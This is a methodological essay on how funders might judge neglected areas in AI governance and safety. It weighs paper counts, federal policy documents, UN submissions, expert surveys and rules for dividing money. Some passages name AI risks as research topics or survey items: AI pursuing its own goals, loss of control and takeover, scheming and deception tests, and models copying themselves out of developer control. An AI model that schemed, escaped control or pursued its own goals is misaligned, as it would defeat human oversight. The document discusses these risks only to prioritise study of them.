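Some researchers instead count who gets meetings with officials. According to the CeSIA essay, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Access can be very unequal even when both sides have plenty of staff. These counts don't show what the meetings covered, so researchers can't use them to identify neglected topics.

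### Counting papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, with help from a language model. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper.

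Companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only about 4 per cent of the companies' papers (67) and 6 per cent of the universities' (217) covered high-risk uses and harms after release, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None of the papers on behavioural risks covered chatbot addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although both were already the subject of lawsuits.

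The researchers found papers on high-risk areas by searching titles and abstracts for a narrow set of keywords. The ones they give for medicine are hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so the search could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The 4 and 6 per cent figures are therefore probably too low. They also have no obvious benchmark, since nobody has established what share of research should go to these areas.

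Whether companies or universities appear to neglect a topic depends on whether one counts papers or citations:

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University citations | Company citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 880 | 1,239 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 78,858 | 119,845 |

Universities published nearly six times as many papers on medicine as companies did, but the companies' papers received more citations. The number of papers is a better guide to how much work is going on, and citations are a better guide to how much other researchers use it, although a single popular paper can account for most of the citations in a category as small as nine papers.

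Neither measure covers unpublished work. A company that monitors how its chatbot affects teenagers may never publish the results, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Where research exists but isn't public, a grant to obtain the companies' data could achieve more than a grant for another outside study. The researchers also recommend this approach, which is unsurprising because they work for a project on AI disclosure. Still, their evidence supports it better than it supports their other explanation, that concern about existential risk has drawn attention away from everyday harms, because counting papers can show where they are scarce but not why.

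### Counting policy documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by which of 24 risks they address. The documents come from the AGORA archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and most are American. The list of risks comes from *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines earlier classifications.

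Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used this coding to study 684 federal documents with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured breadth, the number of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that set out specific measures against it. Some of their results are:

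| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 5% |
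| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | none |

Security gets nearly nine times as much attention as AI systems that pursue their own goals when judged by breadth, but does slightly worse when judged by depth. The smaller group has only 38 documents, so a change of two or three would reverse the depth result.

The coding has known errors. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to count a document as covering a risk when it merely uses the language of governance. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misapplies "governance failure", so that category's second place in the table deserves little weight. The zero for AI welfare is more reliable, because this kind of error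 inflates counts.

Hung and colleagues also compared coverage with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is. They converted each rating from 1 to 5 into a score from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention it, so the gap is about 0.8. A moderately vulnerable sector, rated 3 and so scored 0.5, would still have a gap of 0.2 if 30 per cent of documents mentioned it. Nearly every sector therefore looks neglected, and the researchers say that only the order of the sectors is informative. The order can still be misleading, because they square the gaps before averaging them, which also gives a high score to a sector with far more coverage than its vulnerability warrants.

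Finance has the largest gap when only breadth of coverage is measured, and finance and health care have the largest gaps when depth is counted too. But AGORA usually excludes general laws that also apply to AI, and both sectors have many of them. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans must still obey lending law. The archive also includes proposals that never passed, so a risk that appears well covered may have no enforceable rule. A funder acting on the finance result would first have to pay a lawyer to find out what existing law doesn't cover.

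Document counts also go out of date. The CeSIA essay cites a tracker that lists 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a number that has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. At that rate, politicians' interest can grow several-fold without appearing in a set of documents that ends in January 2026.

### What 1,534 submissions show

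CeSIA searched for exact words in the 1,534 written submissions to a consultation that the United Nations held before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It found "cyber" in 518 of them, biorisk in 32, and "takeover", meaning AI seizing power from people, in one. In an essay, CeSIA presented this as evidence that almost nobody in AI policy talks about existential risk, even among organisations interested enough to respond.

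A reader then had a language model check each submission for discussion of loss of control or similar dangers, regardless of wording. The model found 108 such submissions, or 7 per cent. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described AI systems that their developers could not reliably "predict, audit, or correct", which is plainly about loss of control but doesn't contain the word "takeover". The essay's author replied that loss of control and existential risk are different things. The author then used another model to read 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had labelled as about AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

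The same submissions therefore support very different claims about neglect:

| What was counted | Submissions | Share | "Cyber" submissions for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% | 1 |
| Loss of control, by meaning | 108 | 7% | 5 |
| AI pursuing its own goals, by software label | 64 | 4% | 8 |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% | 35 |
| Explicitly existential, by meaning | about 9 | 0.6% | 58 |
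| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% | 518 |

If someone used these counts as a rough measure of neglectedness, choosing "takeover" rather than loss of control would change the result by a factor of 108. That is about four points on 80,000 Hours' scale, as large as the gap the organisation wants to see before it trusts a ranking. Even the five-to-one ratio is unreliable, because the cyber count comes from a word search, while the loss of control count comes from reading the submissions for meaning. Nobody has reported reading the submissions for cyber risk that way.

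Word searches also count critics as supporters. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, mentions existential threats only to ask for "no nonsense" about AI being one. CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations that work on digital rights, mention biosecurity to ask the UN to move beyond it. A language model can catch these cases, and the reader's check separated out a small number of sceptical or neutral mentions. But a model has trouble with vague wording. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists "loss of control in high-stakes contexts" among possible causes of harm. That phrase might mean a rogue superintelligence or a hospital system that nobody can override.

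An organisation may be concerned about a risk that its submission doesn't mention. Some answers were limited to 300 words, which left little room to list risks. The CeSIA essay also describes a joint statement to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. They named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials would dismiss the statement. A count of the risks mentioned, whether by keyword or by meaning, would record no interest from these organisations.

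The best available estimates are that 7 per cent of respondents raised loss of control and 0.6 per cent described it as a threat to humanity's survival. Both figures are low, so the essay's broad point still holds. But IT-Online reports that the respondents included governments, companies and academics as well as campaign groups, and the figures measure what they chose to tell the UN, not how much money or labour the problem receives.

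### When the measures disagree

The control of advanced AI is one of the less neglected problems when measured by papers, since companies concentrate their safety research on making models behave as intended. It is among the more neglected when measured by federal documents, with 38 mentions in 684. Misinformation and fraud show the opposite pattern. Strauss and colleagues, who searched for spam and phishing along with misinformation, found only eight company papers, while 91 federal documents mention false or misleading information and 160 mention fraud, scams and manipulation. A funder who counted papers would therefore move money towards misinformation, while one who counted documents would move it towards control. This disagreement suggests that misinformation needs more research on deployed systems and that control needs more attention from policymakers.

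Finance and health care score low on both measures, which is a stronger reason to look into them than a low score on either measure alone. However, narrow keywords and missing general laws might still explain both results.

Strauss and colleagues found only about 22 papers in five years on AI auditing, standards and disclosure combined, while 163 federal documents mention a lack of transparency and 72 of them propose specific measures. The comparison is loose because transparency covers much more than audits, but it favours the university's study over the campaign for a law. It doesn't help in judging the fellowship, because the need for that depends on how many qualified auditors there are.

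## What do experts rank first, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Counts of papers, people and documents show where work is scarce, but not whether the missing work matters or whether money would produce it. Several groups have therefore asked experts to judge both. The rankings differ a good deal, partly because the groups asked different people and partly because some asked about risks, some about research areas and some about policies.

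### Early surveys of goals and practices

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* came closest to the question a governance funder faces. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities, a think tank, invited 229 people it believed knew about AI governance aimed at the long-term future, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. Rethink Priorities defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Wider use of outside audits would be an intermediate goal, and the campaign group's audit law would be one intervention that serves that goal.

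Respondents also gave their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI. These plans could explain disagreements about goals. Someone whose plan relies on a treaty has more reason to fund verification than someone whose plan relies on one careful company staying ahead. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, commissioned the project, but Rethink Priorities shares even the summary of results only on request, which makes it hard for other people to test the ranking in public.

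*New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported what 51 experts thought of 50 safety and governance practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. For every practice but one, most respondents agreed that the companies should adopt it, and they overwhelmingly supported audits by outsiders. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund audits, but it doesn't show which practices experts would put first, because respondents could endorse all 50 without choosing between them.

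### 105 research areas and 53 raters

In *Expert Survey*, a report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the best options from the merely good ones. They listed 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with those listed first on papers that exemplified each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of the researchers rated at least one area. They made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per respondent and 5.2 per area.

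Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

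Tractability here differs from tractability in the ITN formula, which concerns a proportional increase in effort. A fixed $10 million is a huge increase for a tiny field and a small one for a large field, so the question partly accounts for neglectedness. Promise includes no other measure of neglectedness.

The table below shows the eight highest-scoring areas and one that scored lower. The last column comes from an adjustment for small samples, explained after the table, which O'Brien and colleagues did not make.

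| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise | Rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 | 11 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 | 6 |
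| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 | 1 |
| Tests of cyber skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 5 | 10 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 | 2 |
| Measuring interactions among agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | 7 | 5 |
| Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | 8 | 7 |
| Methods and metrics for evaluation | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 | 14 | 3 |

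O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy work, so a funder can't use their ranking to judge whether an audit law beats any of these. Their full list included "auditing mechanisms", which is close to the university's study, but it was one of 29 areas they dropped for having two or fewer ratings on either question. They also dropped every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. A reader who sees only the 76 ranked areas could easily mistake a shortage of raters for a low opinion of these subjects.

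Some areas scored at least 4 for importance but much less for tractability. Controlling access to AI systems had the largest gap (4.75 against 2.75), followed by securing the supply chain (4.57 against 3.00). Others included confidential computing, which protects data and models while a chip is processing them, and stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's control. The low scores mean only that raters doubted how much $10 million could achieve in two years. *Expert Survey*, IAPS's web summary of the results, calls for more substantial investments of time and research in such areas, and the full study suggests that governments could supply the larger sums. A foundation with $100 million to spend on security would need new tractability ratings based on that budget.

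### How much one rating can change

Three people rated the importance of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and their average of 4.67 means they gave two 5s and a 4. If one of them had given a rating one point lower, the area's promise score would have fallen from 20.22 to 18.78 and its rank from second to fifth. If the person who gave a 4 had given a 5, it would have ranked first. If one importance rating and one tractability rating had each been a point lower, it would have ranked 14th.

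The search for hidden abilities has 16 ratings on each question, and its score is much steadier. Lowering one importance rating by a point reduces its promise score from 18.59 to 18.33 and moves it down one place in the ranking.

Averages of only a few ratings are more likely to be extreme, so areas with few ratings tend to land at the top or bottom of a ranking. The top three areas here had three or four ratings per question, and the bottom three had three. One simple correction gives every area two extra ratings of 3, the neutral score, on each question. This barely affects an area with 16 ratings but moves an area with three much closer to the middle. With this correction, monitoring AI agents comes first, and the tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks fall to 11th. The number of extra ratings is arbitrary, so the adjusted order isn't the true one either. But testing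 and monitoring stay near the top in both rankings, so a funder can trust that broad result more than any area's exact place.

O'Brien and colleagues also misapplied their own cut-off. They describe their 15 most promising areas as averaging at least 4 on both questions, yet safety in interactions among agents scores 3.86 for tractability, and research into how language models reason scores 3.50. Two areas that pass, ranked 16th and 19th, are missing. Exactly 15 areas meet the stated cut-off, so the list seems to contain the 15 highest scores instead of the 15 areas that qualified. As a result, research into how models reason appears both among the most promising areas and among those too hard for $10 million.

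### What the promise score measures

Even with hundreds of ratings per area, multiplying the averages would be misleading, because the ratings measure how strongly experts agree that an area's benefit would be significant, not how far it would exceed that threshold. An expert who was sure that one area would prevent a $20 billion loss and that another would prevent a pandemic that kills millions would rate both 5.

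The size of the gap between one score and the next is also unknown. Suppose area X scores 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, and area Y scores 4 for both. Y has the higher promise score, which is the product of the two, by 16 to 15. But if each step in importance stood for ten times as much harm prevented, and each step in tractability for twice as much progress, X would be worth five times as much as Y. The survey doesn't show how respondents interpreted the steps.

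Averaging before multiplying can also hide disagreement. If one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5, both averages are 3 and promise is 9, although each rater's own product is 5. Something similar may have happened with AI architectures whose safety can be verified. Its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, so the mildly favourable averages of 3.92 and 3.33 combine very different opinions. A funder willing to take risks might want to hear from the people who gave it 5s.

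Respondents also chose which categories to rate, and IAPS encouraged them to pick those in which they had expertise. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it means that different people rated each area, probably including many who work in it. If an area deserves a 4 on both questions but the specialists rating it each mark its importance a point too high, its promise score rises from 16 to 20, which moves it from 19th place to fourth. Specialists don't always rate their own area highly, and the three people who rated the mathematics of how models are optimised gave it an average importance of 2. But responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check who was rating their own work.

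Who chose to reply may have had a similar effect. The invitation page explained that the results would inform funding priorities, so people who thought their field could use $10 million had more reason to take part than people who didn't. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal. But each respondent rated about ten areas from fields of their own choosing, so it would be surprising if many had found none.

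The claim that the top areas lack money has weaker support. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five mentioned a lack of funding for talented people as the main obstacle. The two-year period in the tractability question ends in early 2027, and funders have greatly increased their AI safety budgets since respondents gave their ratings.

### A scale that runs to 100

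*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) handles some of these difficulties differently. The agenda comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and the research organisation RAND. It does include policy, so a national strategy and a piece of hardware can appear on the same list.

They began with interviews with five experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society suggested more and then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort each would take. Two researchers searched public sources from roughly the past five years for existing projects large enough to make substantial progress. The calculation covered 68 projects in all:

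cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 have the same ordinary average as 5, 5 and 2, but after conversion the first set averages 10 and the second about 67.

The conversion lets a project that might be extremely valuable stand out from one that everybody quite likes. It also lets a single rater change a project's average a lot. If all 14 workshop participants rated a project 4 and one then changed to a 5, its average would rise by 64 per cent, from 10 to 16.4. On the ordinary scale it would rise by less than 2 per cent. Because the panel is so small, the order within each of these lists is only slightly more reliable than the order in the IAPS survey.

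| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for rigorous mock attacks on AI systems |
| 3 | Permissions for what AI agents may do | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
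| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI might attack the computers it runs on |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware to protect models | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard terminology |
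| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Only information sharing and risk management for agents are on both lists. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the cost-effective projects are mostly shared tools the field lacks, while the important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. The formula also favours smaller projects. With invented scores, a project with an importance of 60, an effort of 5 and five competitors scores 60 ÷ (5 × 6), or 2. A resource hub with an importance of 8, an effort of 2 and no competitors scores 4. If the researchers had overlooked one existing hub, the correct score would be 2.

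The formula is this sensitive to a single missed project because it measures neglectedness by counting projects. A $100 million government programme and a small non-profit each add one to the count, and secret work adds nothing. The formula also divides the value equally among everyone working on a problem, which gives the average contribution, but a funder needs to know how much one more project would add. If one group has already done most of the work, a second may add far less than half the value. If the problem needs two independent teams, the second may add more than half.

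Commercial interests are another reason for some caution about the rankings. According to the agenda's disclosure statement, auditing protocols and specifications for mock attacks, both on the lists above, could expand the market for Irregular's services, and Irregular's researchers helped design the method. RAND gave that statement to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them to look for bias. Irregular's influence on the importance scores was also limited because the workshop participants chose them. Even so, a funder considering AI audits would want to see them supported by people who don't sell them.

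Other groups avoid the difficulties of scoring by not ranking subjects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, groups its subjects by type of work, such as assessing risks and developing trustworthy systems. Such a list implies less precision than a ranking, but it doesn't help a funder who can afford only one subject decide which to choose.

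### Ranking the risks themselves

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, this can remove disagreements caused by misread definitions and makes it harder for senior people to dominate.

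For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). In a scenario without further measures against AI risks, the most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied at an average severity of 3.49. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics (12.0 to 21.6). These intervals overlap, so even with 272 people the order of the two is uncertain.

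For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 at 85 per cent or more, but adding up overlapping risks counts some disasters twice. The overlap also means a funder can't tell from these figures how much total danger would remain if one risk disappeared.

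The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that these may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture. The IAPS survey pairs 100 deaths with $10 billion, or $100 million per death, whereas the Delphi study pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Neither group meant to put a price on life, but the Delphi study's financial threshold is much lower relative to its death threshold than the IAPS survey's is, which would tend to raise the rank of risks that mainly cost money.

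The experts then considered a scenario in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, accompanies these five with experts' comments on why such risks persist. Staying above 10 per cent doesn't necessarily make a risk intractable. A risk that fell from 21.5 to 10.1 per cent would stay above that level despite more than halving, while one that fell from 16.6 to 9.9 per cent would drop below it after a smaller fall. A funder should look at the size of the fall and at the cost of the measures, though the panel did not estimate the cost.

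The severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so experts rating risks to AI welfare had to adapt the human rights category. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing, and Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main chart.

MIT reports that the panel included risk managers from financial services and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the results. The panel judged finance to be among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security. A different panel might have chosen differently. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts in 2026, their top concerns included disruption to jobs,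 democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them.

### Where the studies agree

Experts rank dangerous capabilities near the top however researchers frame the question. The Delphi panel rated them joint first for severity with competitive dynamics, and six of the top ten areas in the IAPS survey involve testing for them. O'Brien and colleagues also cite the 2023 survey of company practices, but it is weaker support because Schuett and colleagues, who ran it, asked what companies should do. If companies test their own models thoroughly, a donor's money may add less.

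Experts in two of the studies also considered confidential computing valuable but difficult. Security experts at the RAND and Irregular workshop ranked it fourth for importance, but it missed their top ten for cost-effectiveness. The IAPS respondents gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. This agreement is more persuasive than either result alone, but the two studies aren't fully independent. For example, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research helped write the security agenda, and O'Brien and colleagues thank him for his insights and feedback.

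The same two studies give different rankings to proving mathematically that a system is safe. It ranks ninth for importance in the security agenda, whereas the nearest area in the IAPS survey ranks 54th of 76. This may be partly because the agenda concerns specific security properties and the survey concerns AI systems in general. The panels also had different backgrounds. Most of the workshop participants worked on cybersecurity, while 84 per cent of the IAPS respondents who described their expertise named machine learning or computer science.

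Concentration of power shows how a problem can drop out of the rankings when the question changes. It is among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study. In the IAPS survey, however, "methods for mitigating power concentration" received too few ratings to be ranked, and neither list in the security agenda includes the problem. The survey of federal documents described earlier found only one with specific measures against concentrated power. Since experts consider the danger serious but the technical lists and American federal policy offer little against it, a funder could reasonably pay someone to work out what could be done, which is a much smaller commitment than funding a solution.

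Policy work also ranks high when researchers include it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reproduces results from a survey of AI safety leaders for the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, in which advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities, and uses them to argue for more advocacy. Most people at a summit on existential security already believe the risks are grave, so their answers are better evidence of what people in the field think it lacks than of what would persuade an outsider.

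For a funder with $10 million for audits, the studies offer the following:

| Study | What experts judged | Respondents | Result for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 53 intermediate goals | 107 | Available only on request |
| Schuett and colleagues | 50 company practices | 51 | Overwhelming support for outside audits |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 105 technical research areas | 53 | Too few ratings |
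| Gekker and colleagues | 68 security projects | 14 on importance, 7 on effort | Seventh for importance, outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | 272 | Not a risk, so not rated |

Experts support audits in general, but the clearest endorsement came from people who didn't have to choose between audits and other priorities. None of the published results compares a study of audit methods with an audit law or a fellowship for auditors. The funder could get more relevant advice by showing all three proposals to a dozen people with no stake in them and asking each to divide the $10 million.

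## How should money be divided among several lines of work?

If a dozen advisers each propose a way to divide $10 million among the audit study, the campaign for the audit law and the auditor fellowship, the funder still has to decide which division is best. The usual rule in economics is to divide the money so that the last dollar does the same amount of good in every line of work. If the last dollar spent on the study does more good than the last dollar spent on the campaign, the funder should move money from the campaign to the study until moving more wouldn't help.

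For a small donor, the rule often means giving everything to one line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audit research and audit advocacy are equally promising, that returns are logarithmic, and that research already has $10 million and advocacy $12 million. The next dollar then does 20 per cent more good in research. A donor with $100,000 should give it all to research, which will still have less than advocacy afterwards. The same applies to any gift up to $2 million. But if a funder gave $8 million to research, the last dollar would do a third less good than the first dollar given to advocacy instead. That funder should give $5 million to research and $3 million to advocacy, which leaves each with $15 million.

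The small donor's choice matters less if the large funder gives second. If the donor has already given research $1 million, the large funder can restore the balance by giving $4.5 million to research and $3.5 million to advocacy. Each line ends up with $15.5 million, so the donor has in effect given $500,000 to each. A donor who wants to change the balance has to pick work that the large funder can't or won't support.

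The rule also assumes that returns diminish. A funder that spreads $10 million over four campaigns that each need $5 million may win none of them.

### Work that needs other work

So far, each line's returns have been assumed to depend only on its own budget. In governance they often depend on other lines too, because advocates need findings to present and researchers need someone to take their findings to officials.

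Suppose a field's output is the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its number of advocates. With 36 researchers and 10 advocates (also invented numbers), output is the square root of 360, or 18.97. One more advocate would raise it by 0.93 and one more researcher by 0.26. The next hire should therefore be an advocate, unless an advocate costs more than about three and a half times as much as a researcher.

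The square root gives each kind of work an exponent of 0.5. If research contributes more, with an exponent of 0.8 and advocacy 0.2, output is 36^0.8 × 10^0.2, or 27.86. Adding a researcher then raises output by 0.62, and adding an advocate raises it by 0.54. At equal salaries, the best ratio of researchers to advocates equals the ratio of their exponents, which is one to one with the square root and four to one with the second formula. The field's actual ratio is 3.6 to one, which is far too many researchers by the first formula and slightly too few by the second.

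Other formulas give other answers for the same 46 people:

| How the two kinds of work combine | Gain from one more researcher | Gain from one more advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other (the average of the two) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the product | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Each needs one of the other (the smaller of the two) | 0 | 1 |

A headcount ratio alone therefore can't show which kind of work is under-resourced. CeSIA's figure, that about a fifth of people in non-technical AI safety organisations do advocacy, is compatible with every row of the table.

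Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, divide spending into research and "influence", which covers personal connections with AI developers as well as passing policy. Users of their model choose how far one can replace the other. If the two are perfect substitutes, the model's optimal plan puts nearly all the money into research, because research is cheaper on the figures they chose. If the two are very poor substitutes, the optimal plan is to spend quickly to build up influence, because the field has less of it than research.

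Nobody has measured these exponents for AI governance, but a funder can still look for signs of which input is holding projects up. If nobody is available to take finished proposals to a legislator, another advocate will probably help more than another researcher. If advocates have meetings but can't answer officials' technical questions, the field probably needs another researcher.

### What a funder gains by spreading its money

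Diminishing returns can justify spreading money across several lines of work even when one is clearly the best. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guessed that once a cause such as AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He then imagined ten approaches to giving, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If one unit of money does 1 unit of good in an ordinary approach, ten units spread evenly do 14 units of good (5 from the best approach and 9 from the rest), while putting all ten in the best approach does only 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good than an even split only if the best approach is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

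An uneven split does better than an even one. The total is highest when the last dollar does equal good in every approach. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, that happens when the best approach gets ten times as much as each of the others. Its share is then slightly over half the budget, and the total rises to about 15.7, so a funder can accept Karnofsky's argument in full and still put most of its money into one approach.

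The argument depends on where returns begin to fall, and Karnofsky's estimate of that dates from 2016. If it still held, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026 would do only about two and a half times as much good as $50 million. The point where returns begin to fall has surely changed, because there are now far more organisations to fund, but I know of no estimate of how much.

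Investors also diversify so that their holdings don't all fail together, but this matters less to a philanthropist. Ten projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, will produce one success on average, whether they are independent or all depend on the same election. Karnofsky argues that a funder whose grants all fail faces nothing like bankruptcy, so it can be risk-neutral, aiming for the highest expected good and accepting any spread of outcomes.

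Independence does matter when one success is enough. If the ten projects are ten routes to the same audit requirement, and a second success adds nothing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent if the routes are independent and 10 per cent if they all depend on one committee chair. A funder should then prefer a state bill and an insurer's requirement to two bills before the same committee. But it can't always choose independent projects. The audit law and the fellowship are worth funding together because each needs the other, which also means that both may fail at once.

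Spreading money also helps a funder learn, though slowly. Karnofsky suggests that if ten very different causes produce no big successes, the funder has some evidence that it is doing something wrong. If a funder believes each cause has a 10 per cent chance of a big success, and is right, all ten will still fail 35 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent if the true chance is 2 per cent. Ten failures therefore multiply the odds that the true chance is 2 per cent rather than 10 per cent by only about 2.3.

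Working in several causes also lets a funder move money quickly when it changes its mind. This requires staff more than large budgets. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who could give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns beyond that. For a funder that is short of staff, as Coefficient says it is, each new line of work takes up staff time that doesn't appear in the grants budget.

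### When the disagreement is about values

Karnofsky's ten approaches were "worldviews", sets of highly debatable beliefs about facts, morality and method that favour a certain kind of giving. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds plausible. His main example compares malaria prevention, which he put at about $100 for each year of human life saved, with campaigns against caging hens, at about one cent for each year of a hen's life. Per dollar, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as malaria prevention if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and none if hens don't matter at all. More research on the campaigns wouldn't settle how much a hen's year matters.

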